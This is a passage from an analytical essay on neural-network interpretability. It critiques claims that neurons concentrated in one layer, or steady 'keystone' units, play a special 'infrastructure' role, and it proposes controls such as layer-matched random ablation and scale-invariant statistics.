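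Even these tests could miss a constant that every model needs. One training run might store it in a single neuron, another might spread it over forty neurons, and a third might put it in the MLP block's bias. It would therefore be useful to compare each block's entire average output as well:

$$b_{\text{out}}+\sum_k \mu_k\,w_{\text{out},k}$$

If these averages correspond across models but the individual neurons don't, then the constant vector recurs, and the neurons are just one of several places to store it.

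## When most of the selected neurons lie in one layer

A ranking of neurons sometimes yields a list that comes mostly from one layer. It is tempting to conclude that this layer has a special function, such as holding the model's infrastructure. That conclusion depends on four premises that usually go unstated:

1. Scores from different layers are on the same scale.
2. The selection rule would have spread the list evenly over the layers if none of them were special.
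3. Chance can't explain the concentration, even though neurons in the same layer tend to resemble one another.
4. A layer that holds many of the selected neurons does something distinctive with them.

### How scale changes with depth

The residual stream tends to grow longer with depth because every block adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. Suppose each of $L$ layers adds a vector $h_l$ of length 1 in an independent random direction. The cross terms average to zero, so

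$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l\Bigr\|^2\Bigr] = L$$

and the stream's typical length is $\sqrt{L}$. After 100 layers, that is 10, so the next layer must write a vector of length about 10 to have as much influence as everything before it. If later layers do write larger vectors, the stream grows faster still. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, which makes it almost five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5.

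*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) connects this growth to deep layers that contribute little. Most language models normalize the stream before each block, so a given change in a larger stream has less effect on the block's output. Deep blocks therefore pass the stream on almost unchanged. In the paper's theory, growth can range from linear to exponential, and the problem is worst when it is exponential.

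To test the idea, they removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and measured accuracy on MMLU. For many layers beyond about the 18th, removal lowered accuracy only slightly. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after each block, the deep layers mattered most. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where normalization occurs, and found the same contrast on ARC-e, a set of easy science questions. However, models this small have little accuracy to lose. The 134-million-parameter models that Srivastava and Kanan (2026) trained in *LayerRoPE* scored between 35% and 38% on ARC-e, where guessing gives about 25%.

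In this literature, "variance" means the spread of the coordinates within one residual stream vector, rather than activation variance across texts. It is roughly the vector's squared length divided by the number of coordinates. A vector can have a large spread and still be the same on every text, so the growth of this variance doesn't show whether neurons in deep layers are more or less steady than others.

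A large stream doesn't necessarily make deep layers useless either. Srivastava and Kanan designed a normalization method that reduces what each block reads and amplifies what it writes. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, this made the stream's variance 4 to 100 times as large as in the standard design, yet the model performed better. With this method, loss also kept improving, almost without interruption, as depth increased to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling, which Sun, Song and colleagues proposed to limit variance, stopped helping beyond 96 layers in the same tests.

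Training history also affects how much a layer contributes. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that later layers contribute more in models that gain layers during training, including models that already use LayerNorm Scaling. Neither a layer's depth nor the size of the residual stream there reliably shows how much the layer contributes.

Normalization removes the residual stream's growth before it reaches the MLP neurons. The scale of a neuron's activations depends instead on learned weights, both the gain that the normalization layer applies to each coordinate and the neuron's own input weights. Srivastava and Kanan examined the gains in 16 models from nine families and found that those before the MLP blocks rise with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains for about 99% of coordinates rise in nearly the same way.

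Suppose the gains in one layer are twice those in another, and the remaining weights are alike. A ReLU neuron with no bias will have activations twice as large and a variance four times as large. A gated neuron multiplies two terms that both double, so when its gate is strongly positive, its activations are about four times as large and its variance about sixteen times as large.

Rising gains don't guarantee rising activations, though, since doubling a layer's gains has no effect if the weights they feed into are halved. Researchers therefore have to measure the scale of activations in each model. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) recorded the outputs of attention and MLP blocks during training and found that variance rose faster with depth in the MLP outputs, but only moderately in both compared with the residual stream.

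### Moving a list without changing the model

Like a single neuron, a whole layer can be rescaled without changing the model's outputs. Multiplying every $w_{\text{in}}$ in a gated block by $c$ and dividing every output weight vector by $c$ makes every variance in the layer $c^2$ times as large.

Suppose a model has 24 layers of equal size, and live neurons in each layer have variances between 0.01 and 10, distributed in the same way. A researcher lists the 100 neurons with the lowest variance:

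| Value of $c$ in layer 24 | Variances in layer 24 | Listed neurons from layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.01 to 10 | About 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 to 100,000 | 0 |

All three versions of the model give the same output for every input, so these counts can't reflect what layer 24 does. A list of the neurons with the highest mean activation would change in the opposite direction, while lists based on the CV or FLAP's score would stay the same.

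Comparing layers with FLAP's score requires another correction. The score measures the absolute size of a change in the stream, but later blocks respond mainly to the stream's direction. Adding a vector of length 1 can turn a stream of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. Dividing each neuron's contribution by the stream's length at that layer and position makes the layers more comparable.

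### How the selection rule shapes the count

A single cut-off for the whole model favors layers with extreme scales. If it selects for low variance, it also favors layers with many dead neurons. In the OPT models, where dead neurons occur only in the first half of the network, a low-variance list could come largely from that half and contain no neurons that are always on.

A quota within each layer has the opposite bias. If a researcher takes the top 1% of neurons from every layer, layers of equal size contribute the same number of neurons, regardless of what the layers do.

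Ji and colleagues begin their search for keystone units with such a quota in each block, and keep only the units that make the list for all four prompts. Suppose the quota is 1% of a block with 14,336 units, or about 143 units per prompt. If the four lists are identical, all 143 are kept, and if they are unrelated, almost certainly none are. The number kept therefore depends on how consistent a block's ranking is across prompts, not on how large its activations are compared with those in other blocks.

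The next stage ranks the remaining neurons and keeps only the top few, so the final counts may differ between blocks. If it compares raw activations across blocks, differences in scale will affect the ranking again.

In the Qwen2.5 models, keystone units are slightly more common near the input and output than in the middle. In the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, they are spread more evenly. An even spread is weak evidence that every layer contributes equally to the model's general processing, because the quota pushes the counts toward an even spread. Qwen2.5's mild U-shape is more informative because it appeared despite the quota. But it could mean that rankings near the two ends are more consistent across prompts, not that those layers are more important.

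Some of the sets are also too small for a detailed layer-by-layer profile. Llama-3.1-8B has 30 keystone units and 32 layers. If each unit fell in a random layer, about 12 layers would have none. Qwen2.5-7B has 966 units in 28 layers, an average of about 35 per layer. With random placement, a layer's count would typically differ from that average by about six.

Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions raises another doubt. In every family, the two versions have almost the same profile, even in Gemma 3, where many of the individual units differ. The profile may therefore come partly from the selection rule. Repeating the search with a single ranking for the whole model, and with several different quotas, would show how much the rule contributes.

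Differences in scale are a less likely explanation for the low CVs of keystone units, because Ji and colleagues normalized the statistics within each layer before plotting them. However, the type of normalization matters, because dividing all of a layer's activations by the same number leaves their CVs unchanged, while subtracting the layer's average changes them. For example, a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CV of 0.1, but subtracting a layer average of 8 reduces its mean to 2 and raises its CV to 0.5.

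### Eighty neurons out of a hundred

Suppose a model has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, as GPT2-medium does, and 80 of the 100 neurons with the lowest variance are in the last layer. If each of the 100 were equally likely to come from any layer, the expected number in the last layer would be $100/24\approx4.2$, with a standard deviation of about 2. The binomial probability of 80 or more would be about $10^{-90}$.

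This test treats the list as 100 independent pieces of evidence. But the neurons in a layer read the same normalized vector, and the same gains affect all of them. If something lowers the scale of the whole layer, many of its neurons will enter the list together. A crude way to allow for this is to suppose that neurons enter in groups, with each group coming from one random layer:

| How neurons enter the list | Independent draws | Probability of at least 80 in the last layer | Probability of at least 80 in any one layer |
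|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 100 | $10^{-90}$ | $2\times10^{-89}$ |
| In groups of 20 | 5 | 0.000015 | 0.00035 |
| All together | 1 | 0.042 | 1 |

The last column applies unless the researcher predicted which layer would stand out. Real neurons don't fall into neat groups, but the example shows how strongly the probability depends on assuming independence. Shuffling the layer labels among the neurons wouldn't solve the problem, because it also treats them as independent. Separately trained models provide better evidence. If the same layer dominates the list in ten models with different random seeds, that is closer to ten independent observations, though their shared architecture could favor that layer.

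Even a correct test would show only that scores differ between layers, and a small difference in scale can produce the count of 80. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of activation variance follows a bell curve in every layer, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of a layer's neurons then have variances within a factor of three of the layer's typical value. The last layer would supply 80 of the 100 lowest variances if its curve were centered only 0.73 lower than the others, which corresponds to variances 5.4 times smaller, or activations 2.3 times smaller. The list comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small shift greatly changes how many neurons pass the cut-off.

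Standardizing the logarithms of the variances within each layer, as An and colleagues did with FLAP's scores, gives every layer in this example the same distribution. When the neurons are ranked again, the last layer's expected count falls from 80 to about 4. If the count had stayed at 60, a simple difference in scale couldn't explain it, and the last layer would have to contain an unusual number of neurons that are steady even compared with others in that layer.

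Standardization can also hide a real difference between layers, because it subtracts each layer's average. If every neuron in the last layer were steadier than those elsewhere, the standardized scores wouldn't show it. A measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the CV with a minimum level of contribution, is better for distinguishing steadier neurons from neurons with smaller activations. The last layer's CVs will be low if its neurons are steadier relative to their means, but ordinary if its activations are simply 2.3 times smaller.

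### Finding something in a layer and changing what the model does

Even if the concentration remains after all these corrections, it shows only where the neurons that meet a statistical criterion are. We may not be able to infer from it what the layer does or where an intervention would have the most effect.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a gap between locating facts in a model and changing them. The paper used Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the name of a fact's subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The method then restores the original internal vectors at a few neighboring layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Strong recovery at a layer suggests that it carries information about the fact.

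"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and then used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. Edits did not work better where recovery was stronger, as they should have if tracing found the best place to edit. The correlation between recovery and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

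ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer's poor results. The figure therefore doesn't show that each layer has a distinct role in editing. An edit in an early layer may work even when tracing identifies a later one, because later layers use the output of earlier ones. Tracing was more informative when Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to match it, by using the noisy input and making the model give the original answer. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than tracing did.

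This is only an analogy, because facts are very different from steady activations. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) is closer to the problem because it includes both a count by layer and ablations. D'Souza scored units in GPT-2 Small by how much more active they were on stereotypical completions than on others. Among the coordinates of MLP block outputs, 33 of the 200 highest scores were in the fifth of the 12 layers. An even spread would give about 17 per layer, and 33 is more than four binomial standard deviations above that.

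The scores are ratios of activations, and some exceed 700,000, which suggests division by numbers near zero. A layer could therefore rank high because many of its activations are small. The 200 scores also aren't independent, since one coordinate can appear several times for different social groups. When D'Souza zeroed the top 100 MLP outputs one at a time, the likelihood of stereotypical completions fell by only 0.03% on average.

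A second experiment used a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of attention heads. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza ranked individual entries of these outputs by Shapley value, an estimate of how much each adds to the probe's accuracy when combined with others. Removing about 400 of the highest-ranked entries reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

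Zeroing those entries inside the models had almost no effect on which sentences the models preferred. GPT-2 Small favored the stereotypical sentence in 55.97% of pairs before the ablation and 55.85% afterward. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share fell from 58.22% to 57.68%. A model with no preference would score 50%.

D'Souza suggests that other parts of the model carry the same information. A separate probe supports this, reaching 73% accuracy from the token embeddings alone, before any attention or MLP block had run. The first probe may instead have relied on differences the model doesn't use when choosing words. Training a new probe on the remaining entries would help show how much information the ablation removed. In either case, these units were informative to a classifier but not important to the model's behavior.

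### A layer with a specific role

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* makes a much better case for a special layer by following one token through the model instead of counting high-ranked neurons. It traces massive activations to what it calls the Massive Emergence Layer (ME layer), which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as large as those of other tokens. At layer 7, it becomes hundreds of times larger. The researchers compared the sizes of the vectors before and after each component in the layer and found that normalization begins the increase and the MLP block then greatly amplifies the result.

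At first sight, it is odd that normalization should treat one token differently. Before it applies its learned gains, RMSNorm gives every token's vector nearly the same length. The first token can therefore come out longer only if more of its vector lies along coordinates with large gains. The study measured this alignment with the share of a token's squared output that falls on the set $K$ of coordinates with the largest gains:

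$$\mathrm{Frac}_t = \frac{\sum_{i\in K}\hat h_{t,i}^2}{\sum_i \hat h_{t,i}^2}$$

Here $\hat h_{t,i}$ is coordinate $i$ of the normalized vector at token $t$. In the ME layer, the share was much higher for the first token than for the others.

The researchers then removed each component. Without the ME layer's MLP block, large values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Without the normalization before that block, the large values persisted but were much smaller. These results support the proposed explanation that the MLP block creates and sustains the large values while normalization affects their size. But large values still appeared without the MLP block, which suggests that this layer isn't their only possible source. Removing the MLP blocks of neighboring layers, one at a time, would show whether the effect is specific to layer 7.

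Other models also showed a sudden increase at one early layer, but the position of this ME layer varied between families. It was layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, layer 4 in both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 2 in Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3-mini. It was layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B but layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, a difference the study doesn't explain.

Another experiment tested interventions on the first token in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. From the ME layer onward, the researchers zeroed some of the coordinates that the attention blocks read, choosing them in three different ways:

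| Coordinates zeroed | PIQA accuracy (%) | ARC-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 |
| Those with the largest normalization gains | 81.03 | 87.54 |
| Random | 56.02 | 57.52 |
| Those with the largest values | 49.24 | 29.10 |

PIQA tests physical common sense with two answer options, and ARC-C tests science knowledge, usually with four. Zeroing the largest values left the model close to guessing on both. The study's own method improved results by less than one percentage point, and the researchers chose the share of coordinates that worked best for it on each benchmark, so the improvement is uncertain. The other two methods did far too much damage for that choice to explain. These experiments confirm that the model depends on what the first token carries, but they don't isolate the ME layer's role, because they also changed the input to later attention blocks.

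The study also reports that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, but doesn't explain why. Its evidence therefore supports the claim that one early layer starts most of the growth that persists through the middle of the model, but doesn't show that this layer controls everything the model does with those values.

Counting selected neurons could easily have missed this layer. Mao and colleagues found that only one to three MLP neurons produce most of the massive activations in the models they studied. If all of them appeared on a list of 100 neurons from a 24-layer model, their layer might contribute three neurons, when chance would predict about four. A layer can supply most of the list because of its scale, and a layer with a specific and important role can supply almost none of it.

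### Checks before naming a special layer

The most useful experiment for a concentrated list is layer-matched random ablation. Suppose 80 selected neurons are in layer 24 and the other 20 are in layers 10 to 15. Each control set should contain 80 random live neurons from layer 24 and match the original list's count in each of the other layers. If ablating the selected neurons does more damage than ablating any of 100 such sets, the selected neurons are unusual even for their layers. If the damage is about the same, the layer may matter, but the ranking hasn't identified special neurons within it. Dravid and colleagues used same-layer controls when they ablated recurring neurons in Pythia-160M.

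Ji and colleagues ran two controls, but neither shows what happens when the keystone units are left intact and their neighbors in the same layer are zeroed. In the first, they zeroed random units of the same type, such as query units, without matching their layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored between 0.702 and 0.718 on MMLU, compared with 0.713 for the intact model. In the second, they replaced each keystone unit with a random unit from the same layer and matrix, and every benchmark score fell to zero. Because this still disrupts the keystone units, it shows only that their neighbors can't replace them.

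Matched controls also help separate a specific function from general damage. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied models that score a chatbot's responses. In a model trained to prefer harmless responses, they zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest mean activation on harmlessness data. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as evidence that the neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other. But on one easy helpfulness test, the intact model chose the better response in only 17.8% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and the ablation raised this to 35.4%. Damage that made the scores more random would also move accuracy toward 50%, whether it started above or below. Zeroing random neurons did less damage, but random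 neurons from the same layers would be a more informative control if neurons with high means are concentrated in particular layers.

A claim that one layer is special should therefore pass these checks:

1. Rescale whole layers in a copy of the model without changing its outputs, and confirm that the list stays the same.
2. Report the counts from a global ranking and from a within-layer ranking, along with the number of live neurons in each layer.
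3. Repeat the ranking without the first token.
4. Test the list on new prompts, and look for the same concentration in models trained from different random seeds.
5. Compare the effect of ablating the selected neurons with that of layer-matched random sets, and also match the size of the neurons' average contributions to the stream where possible.
6. Ablate equally large sets in other layers to see whether the damage is specific to the layer in question.
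7. Report the results of both zero and mean ablation.
8. State the proposed function precisely enough to predict a particular result, such as the disappearance of massive activations or a change in confidence, and test for that result instead of relying only on a fall in overall accuracy.

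## Whether "infrastructure" units form a meaningful category

Anyone can rank a model's units by steadiness, cut the ranking somewhere and give the result a name. The name is worth having only if membership reveals something further about a unit. "Infrastructure" promises a lot, because it suggests that the rest of the model's processing depends on these units. Four tests help to tell a real category from a named list:

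1. The line between members and non-members doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold.
2. The members share a mechanism.
3. Membership predicts something that researchers didn't use to define it.
4. Membership stays much the same when the prompts, the statistic or the model changes.

A category that fails most of the tests is probably little more than a list, but it can fail some and still be useful. The category of tall people has no sharp boundary, for example, yet height still predicts who has to duck under a low doorway.

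### Is there a gap?

If infrastructure units were a separate kind, a histogram of steadiness should have two peaks with few units between them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues instead describe keystone units in the tail of the distribution, beyond a dense cloud of ordinary units. A cut-off on a continuous quantity would produce the same pattern. Keystone units' share of all units also varies about a hundredfold from model to model.

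If researchers zero units in order of activity, the model collapses at some point, but a sudden collapse doesn't require a gap between the units. A rope loaded one gram at a time snaps at a definite load, even though the last gram is no different from the others. A defender of the category can fairly argue that the boundary lies in the model's behavior, since researchers don't get to choose where the collapse happens, but that point also depends on the order of removal and on which set sizes they try.

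### One mechanism or several?

Units that look steady include neurons that track position, neurons that write massive activations and, on some prompt sets, neurons that adjust confidence. These three kinds of neuron work in quite different ways. The keystone units may be just as mixed, since Ji and colleagues found them in all six kinds of matrix they plotted. A unit in a query matrix helps determine which positions an attention head attends to, while a unit in the MLP's output matrix adds a vector to the residual stream.

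A category can reasonably rest on function alone. Disc brakes and drum brakes work differently, but both are brakes because they slow the vehicle, which someone can test. "Supports processing in general", however, is so vague that almost any important unit would qualify. Someone who knew only that a unit was infrastructure couldn't predict whether removing it would change the model's confidence, eliminate an attention sink or do something else.

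Attention sinks might still provide a common mechanism for some keystone units. Ji and colleagues recorded activations on generated tokens, so their list would exclude a neuron that fires only on the first token of the prompt but could include a query unit that makes every later token attend to that token. Researchers could test this by replacing the activations of the keystone query units with their means and measuring how much attention the first token loses, compared with doing the same to other strongly active query units.

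### Does membership predict anything new?

Collapse on removal can't count as a prediction about keystone units, because Ji and colleagues used it to choose them. Their fine-tuning experiments, which updated either all the weights or only those of the keystone units, are a better test. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keystone-only training changed 90 rows or columns of 4,096 weights each, or about 370,000 weights. Besides the training on mathematics, they trained separate copies on 10,000 examples from WildGuard, a safety dataset, to classify requests as safe or unsafe. These are the accuracies in percent:

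| Test | 8B: before | All weights | Keystone only | 1B: before | All weights | Keystone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.60 | 31.40 | 51.20 | 23.60 | 25.00 | 29.80 |
| GSM8K | 83.40 | 70.05 | 84.31 | 29.26 | 45.03 | 50.27 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.59 | 8.15 | 16.74 | 3.85 | 5.33 | 6.96 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 6.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
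| MGSM | 77.2 | 60.8 | 76.6 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| EvalPlus | 53.2 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| WildGuard (separate training) | 71.45 | 75.65 | 82.82 | 52.03 | 69.22 | 73.40 |

The larger model gained little in mathematics, solving one more of the 30 AIME competition problems in this set. It improved more on WildGuard, where training the keystone units raised its accuracy by 11 points, compared with 4 for training everything.

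These gains are hard to attribute to the choice of units without a random set for comparison. A lower learning rate might also have kept full fine-tuning from making the larger model worse at mathematics. The scoring counts only boxed answers, so some of the smaller model's improvement could come from learning to box its answers.

Ji and colleagues suggest that keystone-only training works by making tiny adjustments to an existing backbone. They report an average change of $5.0\times10^{-8}$ per keystone weight in the larger model, compared with $2.7\times10^{-4}$ under full fine-tuning. The smaller figure is surprising because a single optimizer step at their learning rate can move a weight by about $2\times10^{-5}$, 400 times as much, and the training took roughly 625 steps.

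One possible explanation is that the average includes the frozen weights in the same matrices. If 0.0072% of the weights moved by $2.7\times10^{-4}$ and the rest didn't change, the average would be about $2\times10^{-8}$, which is close to the reported value. In that case, the keystone weights changed at least as much as in full fine-tuning, so the adjustments weren't tiny.

In the category's defense, the keystone set passed the only test of this kind that anyone has run on it. A harder test would repeat the training with 90 random units from the same matrices, and again with 90 units that are equally active but much less steady. If the keystone units still did best, membership in the set would predict a useful property that isn't part of the definition.

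### How stable is membership?

The keystone lists change very little when the questions change, though the prompt groups all had the same format. Their stability under further training is less clear. Gemma-3-1B has 218 keystone units before instruction tuning and 96 afterward, so the intersection over union of the two sets can't exceed 44%. The limit is 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2% for Mixtral-8x7B.

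Ji and colleagues nevertheless report high overlap for the Llama 3 models, so they probably measure it as a share of the smaller set. If instruction tuning mostly adds units to an existing core, as they suggest, that would be a meaningful kind of stability. But Gemma 3 doesn't fit this pattern, because many of its original keystone units drop out.

Changing the statistic is a bigger problem for the category, because rankings by low variance and by low coefficient of variation may have little in common. Comparing separately trained models is harder still, because the usual way of matching neurons fails when their activations are constant. The best reply is that different lists can contain different neurons that serve the same functions.

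Biologists have met this problem with housekeeping genes, which every tissue supposedly expresses at a steady level to keep its cells alive. One widely used list has 3,804 human genes. According to *Housekeeping gene dysregulation in psoriasis*, a gene qualifies for this list if its expression is detectable in every tissue examined, varies little between tissues, and never differs from its average by a factor of four or more. Other groups have used different rules, tissues and instruments. Zhang, Li and Sun (2015), in *Do Housekeeping Genes Exist?*, compared 15 published lists, which together covered 187 tissue and cell types and named 12,517 genes. Only one gene was on all 15. On average, two lists shared 62% of the genes on the shorter one, and lists made with the same measuring technique tended to cluster together. The lists agreed far more on which biological processes their genes serve.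 Joshi, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *What are housekeeping genes?*, found that essential genes tend to have steadier expression, but that some steadily expressed genes aren't essential. *Identifying stably expressed genes from multiple RNA-Seq data sets* cites a comparison in which five traditional plant housekeeping genes failed a numerical test of stability.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that biologists might do better to define housekeeping functions and let the genes that perform them differ between tissues. Researchers could do the same for language models. For example, every model might need some way to regulate confidence, but different models might use different neurons for it. This would preserve a category of general functions but not one of steady units, because the neurons that perform a general function would not have to be steady.

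### Steadiness and importance

Some neurons matter because their outputs vary in a particular way. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, looked for neurons whose outputs have an unusual distribution. For each row of an MLP block's weight matrices, they recorded the product of the weights and the input over many tokens, before any activation function. They rescaled these values to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured their distance from a bell curve:

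$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(z)-\Phi^{-1}(z)\right|dz$$

Here $F^{-1}(z)$ is the value that a fraction $z$ of the neuron's rescaled outputs fall below, and $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the corresponding value for the bell curve. The result, called the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell curve. One randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B scored 0.050, while one of the unusual ones, called *Wasserstein neurons*, scored 0.524. The rescaling removes information about how steady a neuron's output is, and an exactly constant neuron has no score.

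Wasserstein neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of inputs. For each pair, they expressed the difference in output as a multiple of the median difference, then divided it by the distance between the inputs as a fraction of the largest distance. If two inputs are a tenth of the largest distance apart and their outputs differ by three times the median, the ratio is 30. A neuron's average ratio correlated strongly with its Wasserstein distance. A constant neuron, by contrast, gives every input the same output.

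To test whether Wasserstein neurons matter, Sawmya and colleagues removed weights from the top 3% of them in each MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B. This hurt performance more than removing weights from the 3% of neurons with the highest mean output, the highest variance or the largest weights. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the Wasserstein neurons' weights, but not when they did the same to random neurons. The experiment may partly measure how hard a neuron is to approximate with few weights, rather than how much the model needs it.

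Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tried a gentler intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs had the highest Wasserstein distance, and raised any negative gate input to zero. This seems a small change because SiLU already turns negative inputs into small values. But to get the same rise in perplexity from the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, they had to alter about 40% of each layer.

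Altering the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops on two grammar tests, while the control intervention had little effect on them. On eight tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, the control raised the error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein intervention. The Wasserstein neurons therefore seem to have a particular role in grammar, which a general measure of damage would not have shown.

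With these neurons included, there is a real example of every combination of steadiness and importance:

| | Dispensable | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Low-variance neurons that Berisha and colleagues pruned from DeiT-Base after moving their means into the bias | Keystone units that Ji and colleagues zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Variable | Attention outputs that distinguish stereotypical sentences in GPT-2 Small, which D'Souza zeroed with almost no effect on the model's preferences | Wasserstein neurons that Sawmya and colleagues pruned heavily in Llama-3-8B |

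The studies in the top row measured steadiness differently, which could explain the contrast between them. Massive activations offer a cleaner comparison. Owen and colleagues found them nearly constant in both LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B, but vital to LLaMA and almost unimportant to Gemma, so similarly steady activations can differ greatly in importance.

Steadiness could still make importance more likely, since the table shows only that each combination exists. But even a strong association would be a poor way to predict whether a particular unit is important. Suppose all 90 keystone units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were among the steadiest 1% of its 1,245,184 units. A unit from that 1% would be a hundred times as likely as an average unit to be keystone, but its chance would still be only 1 in 138. We can't safely infer that a unit is important because it is steady, or unimportant because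 it varies.

### A category tested for specificity

By contrast, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons by function and then tested the grouping on new tasks. They asked whether models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

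Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by multiplying its change in activation by its estimated effect on the answer, which is essentially the formula that Arora and colleagues used. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The sets of neurons kept for two tasks from the same domain had an average intersection over union of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

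They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another, replacing each activation with its value on the altered version of the new problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, but only 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains:

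| Neurons ablated | Value from altered prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Both types of ablation did more damage within the domain in every case, but the size of the effect differed. Replacing activations with values from the altered prompt pushes the model toward a wrong answer, whereas replacing them with the mean mostly just removes information. For physical reasoning, the drop within the domain shrinks from 14.9 points with altered-prompt values to 1.8 with the mean, which suggests that these neurons are specialized but that the model usually works without them.

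These groups have no sharp boundary either, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. As the cut-off widened, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4, but the difference remained statistically significant at every cut-off. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. A supporter of infrastructure units could answer the threshold objection in the same way, by showing that the important results hold across many cut-offs.

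The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where the difference in ablation damage was not statistically significant across the six models. Similar formats may also explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, give two worked examples and ask for a short label. But shared wording and format probably don't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

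Constant neurons score zero under this formula, so the method can't find them. The test of specificity is also harder to apply to infrastructure units, because removing them should harm every domain, as would crude damage to the model. To get around this, researchers could use the control that Kong and colleagues used. They would ablate the suspected infrastructure units, then ablate enough other units to raise perplexity by the same amount, and compare which abilities suffer. If the patterns of damage were the same, there would be little reason to think the suspected units had a role of their own.

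### What the name adds

The strongest argument for treating keystone units as special is that zeroing just a few of them seriously damages the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues had to zero about 800 times as many random units to raise perplexity on C4 almost as much. The search also returns nearly the same units when the questions change, so it clearly reflects a real property of the model.

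Damage from ablation is weak support for the word "infrastructure", because removing units can break a model without revealing what they do. The name suggests a function before anyone has shown one, which can influence how researchers interpret later results. If ablating an "infrastructure" unit harms arithmetic, for example, they may attribute this to general damage and never check whether the unit has a specific role in arithmetic.

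A sensible middle position is to use the category for screening, much as doctors use a cheap test to decide who needs a closer examination. A screening label only has to pick out interesting units more often than chance would, with mistakes that do little harm, even if the category has no natural boundary and its units share no mechanism.

Ji and colleagues, for example, propose compression methods that take special care to preserve keystone units. An engineer who wants to store most of a model's weights less precisely only needs to know which units are risky to disturb. Protecting 90 units takes almost no extra storage, even if half of them turn out not to need it. An explanation of how the model works has to meet a higher standard, because it depends on what the units do.

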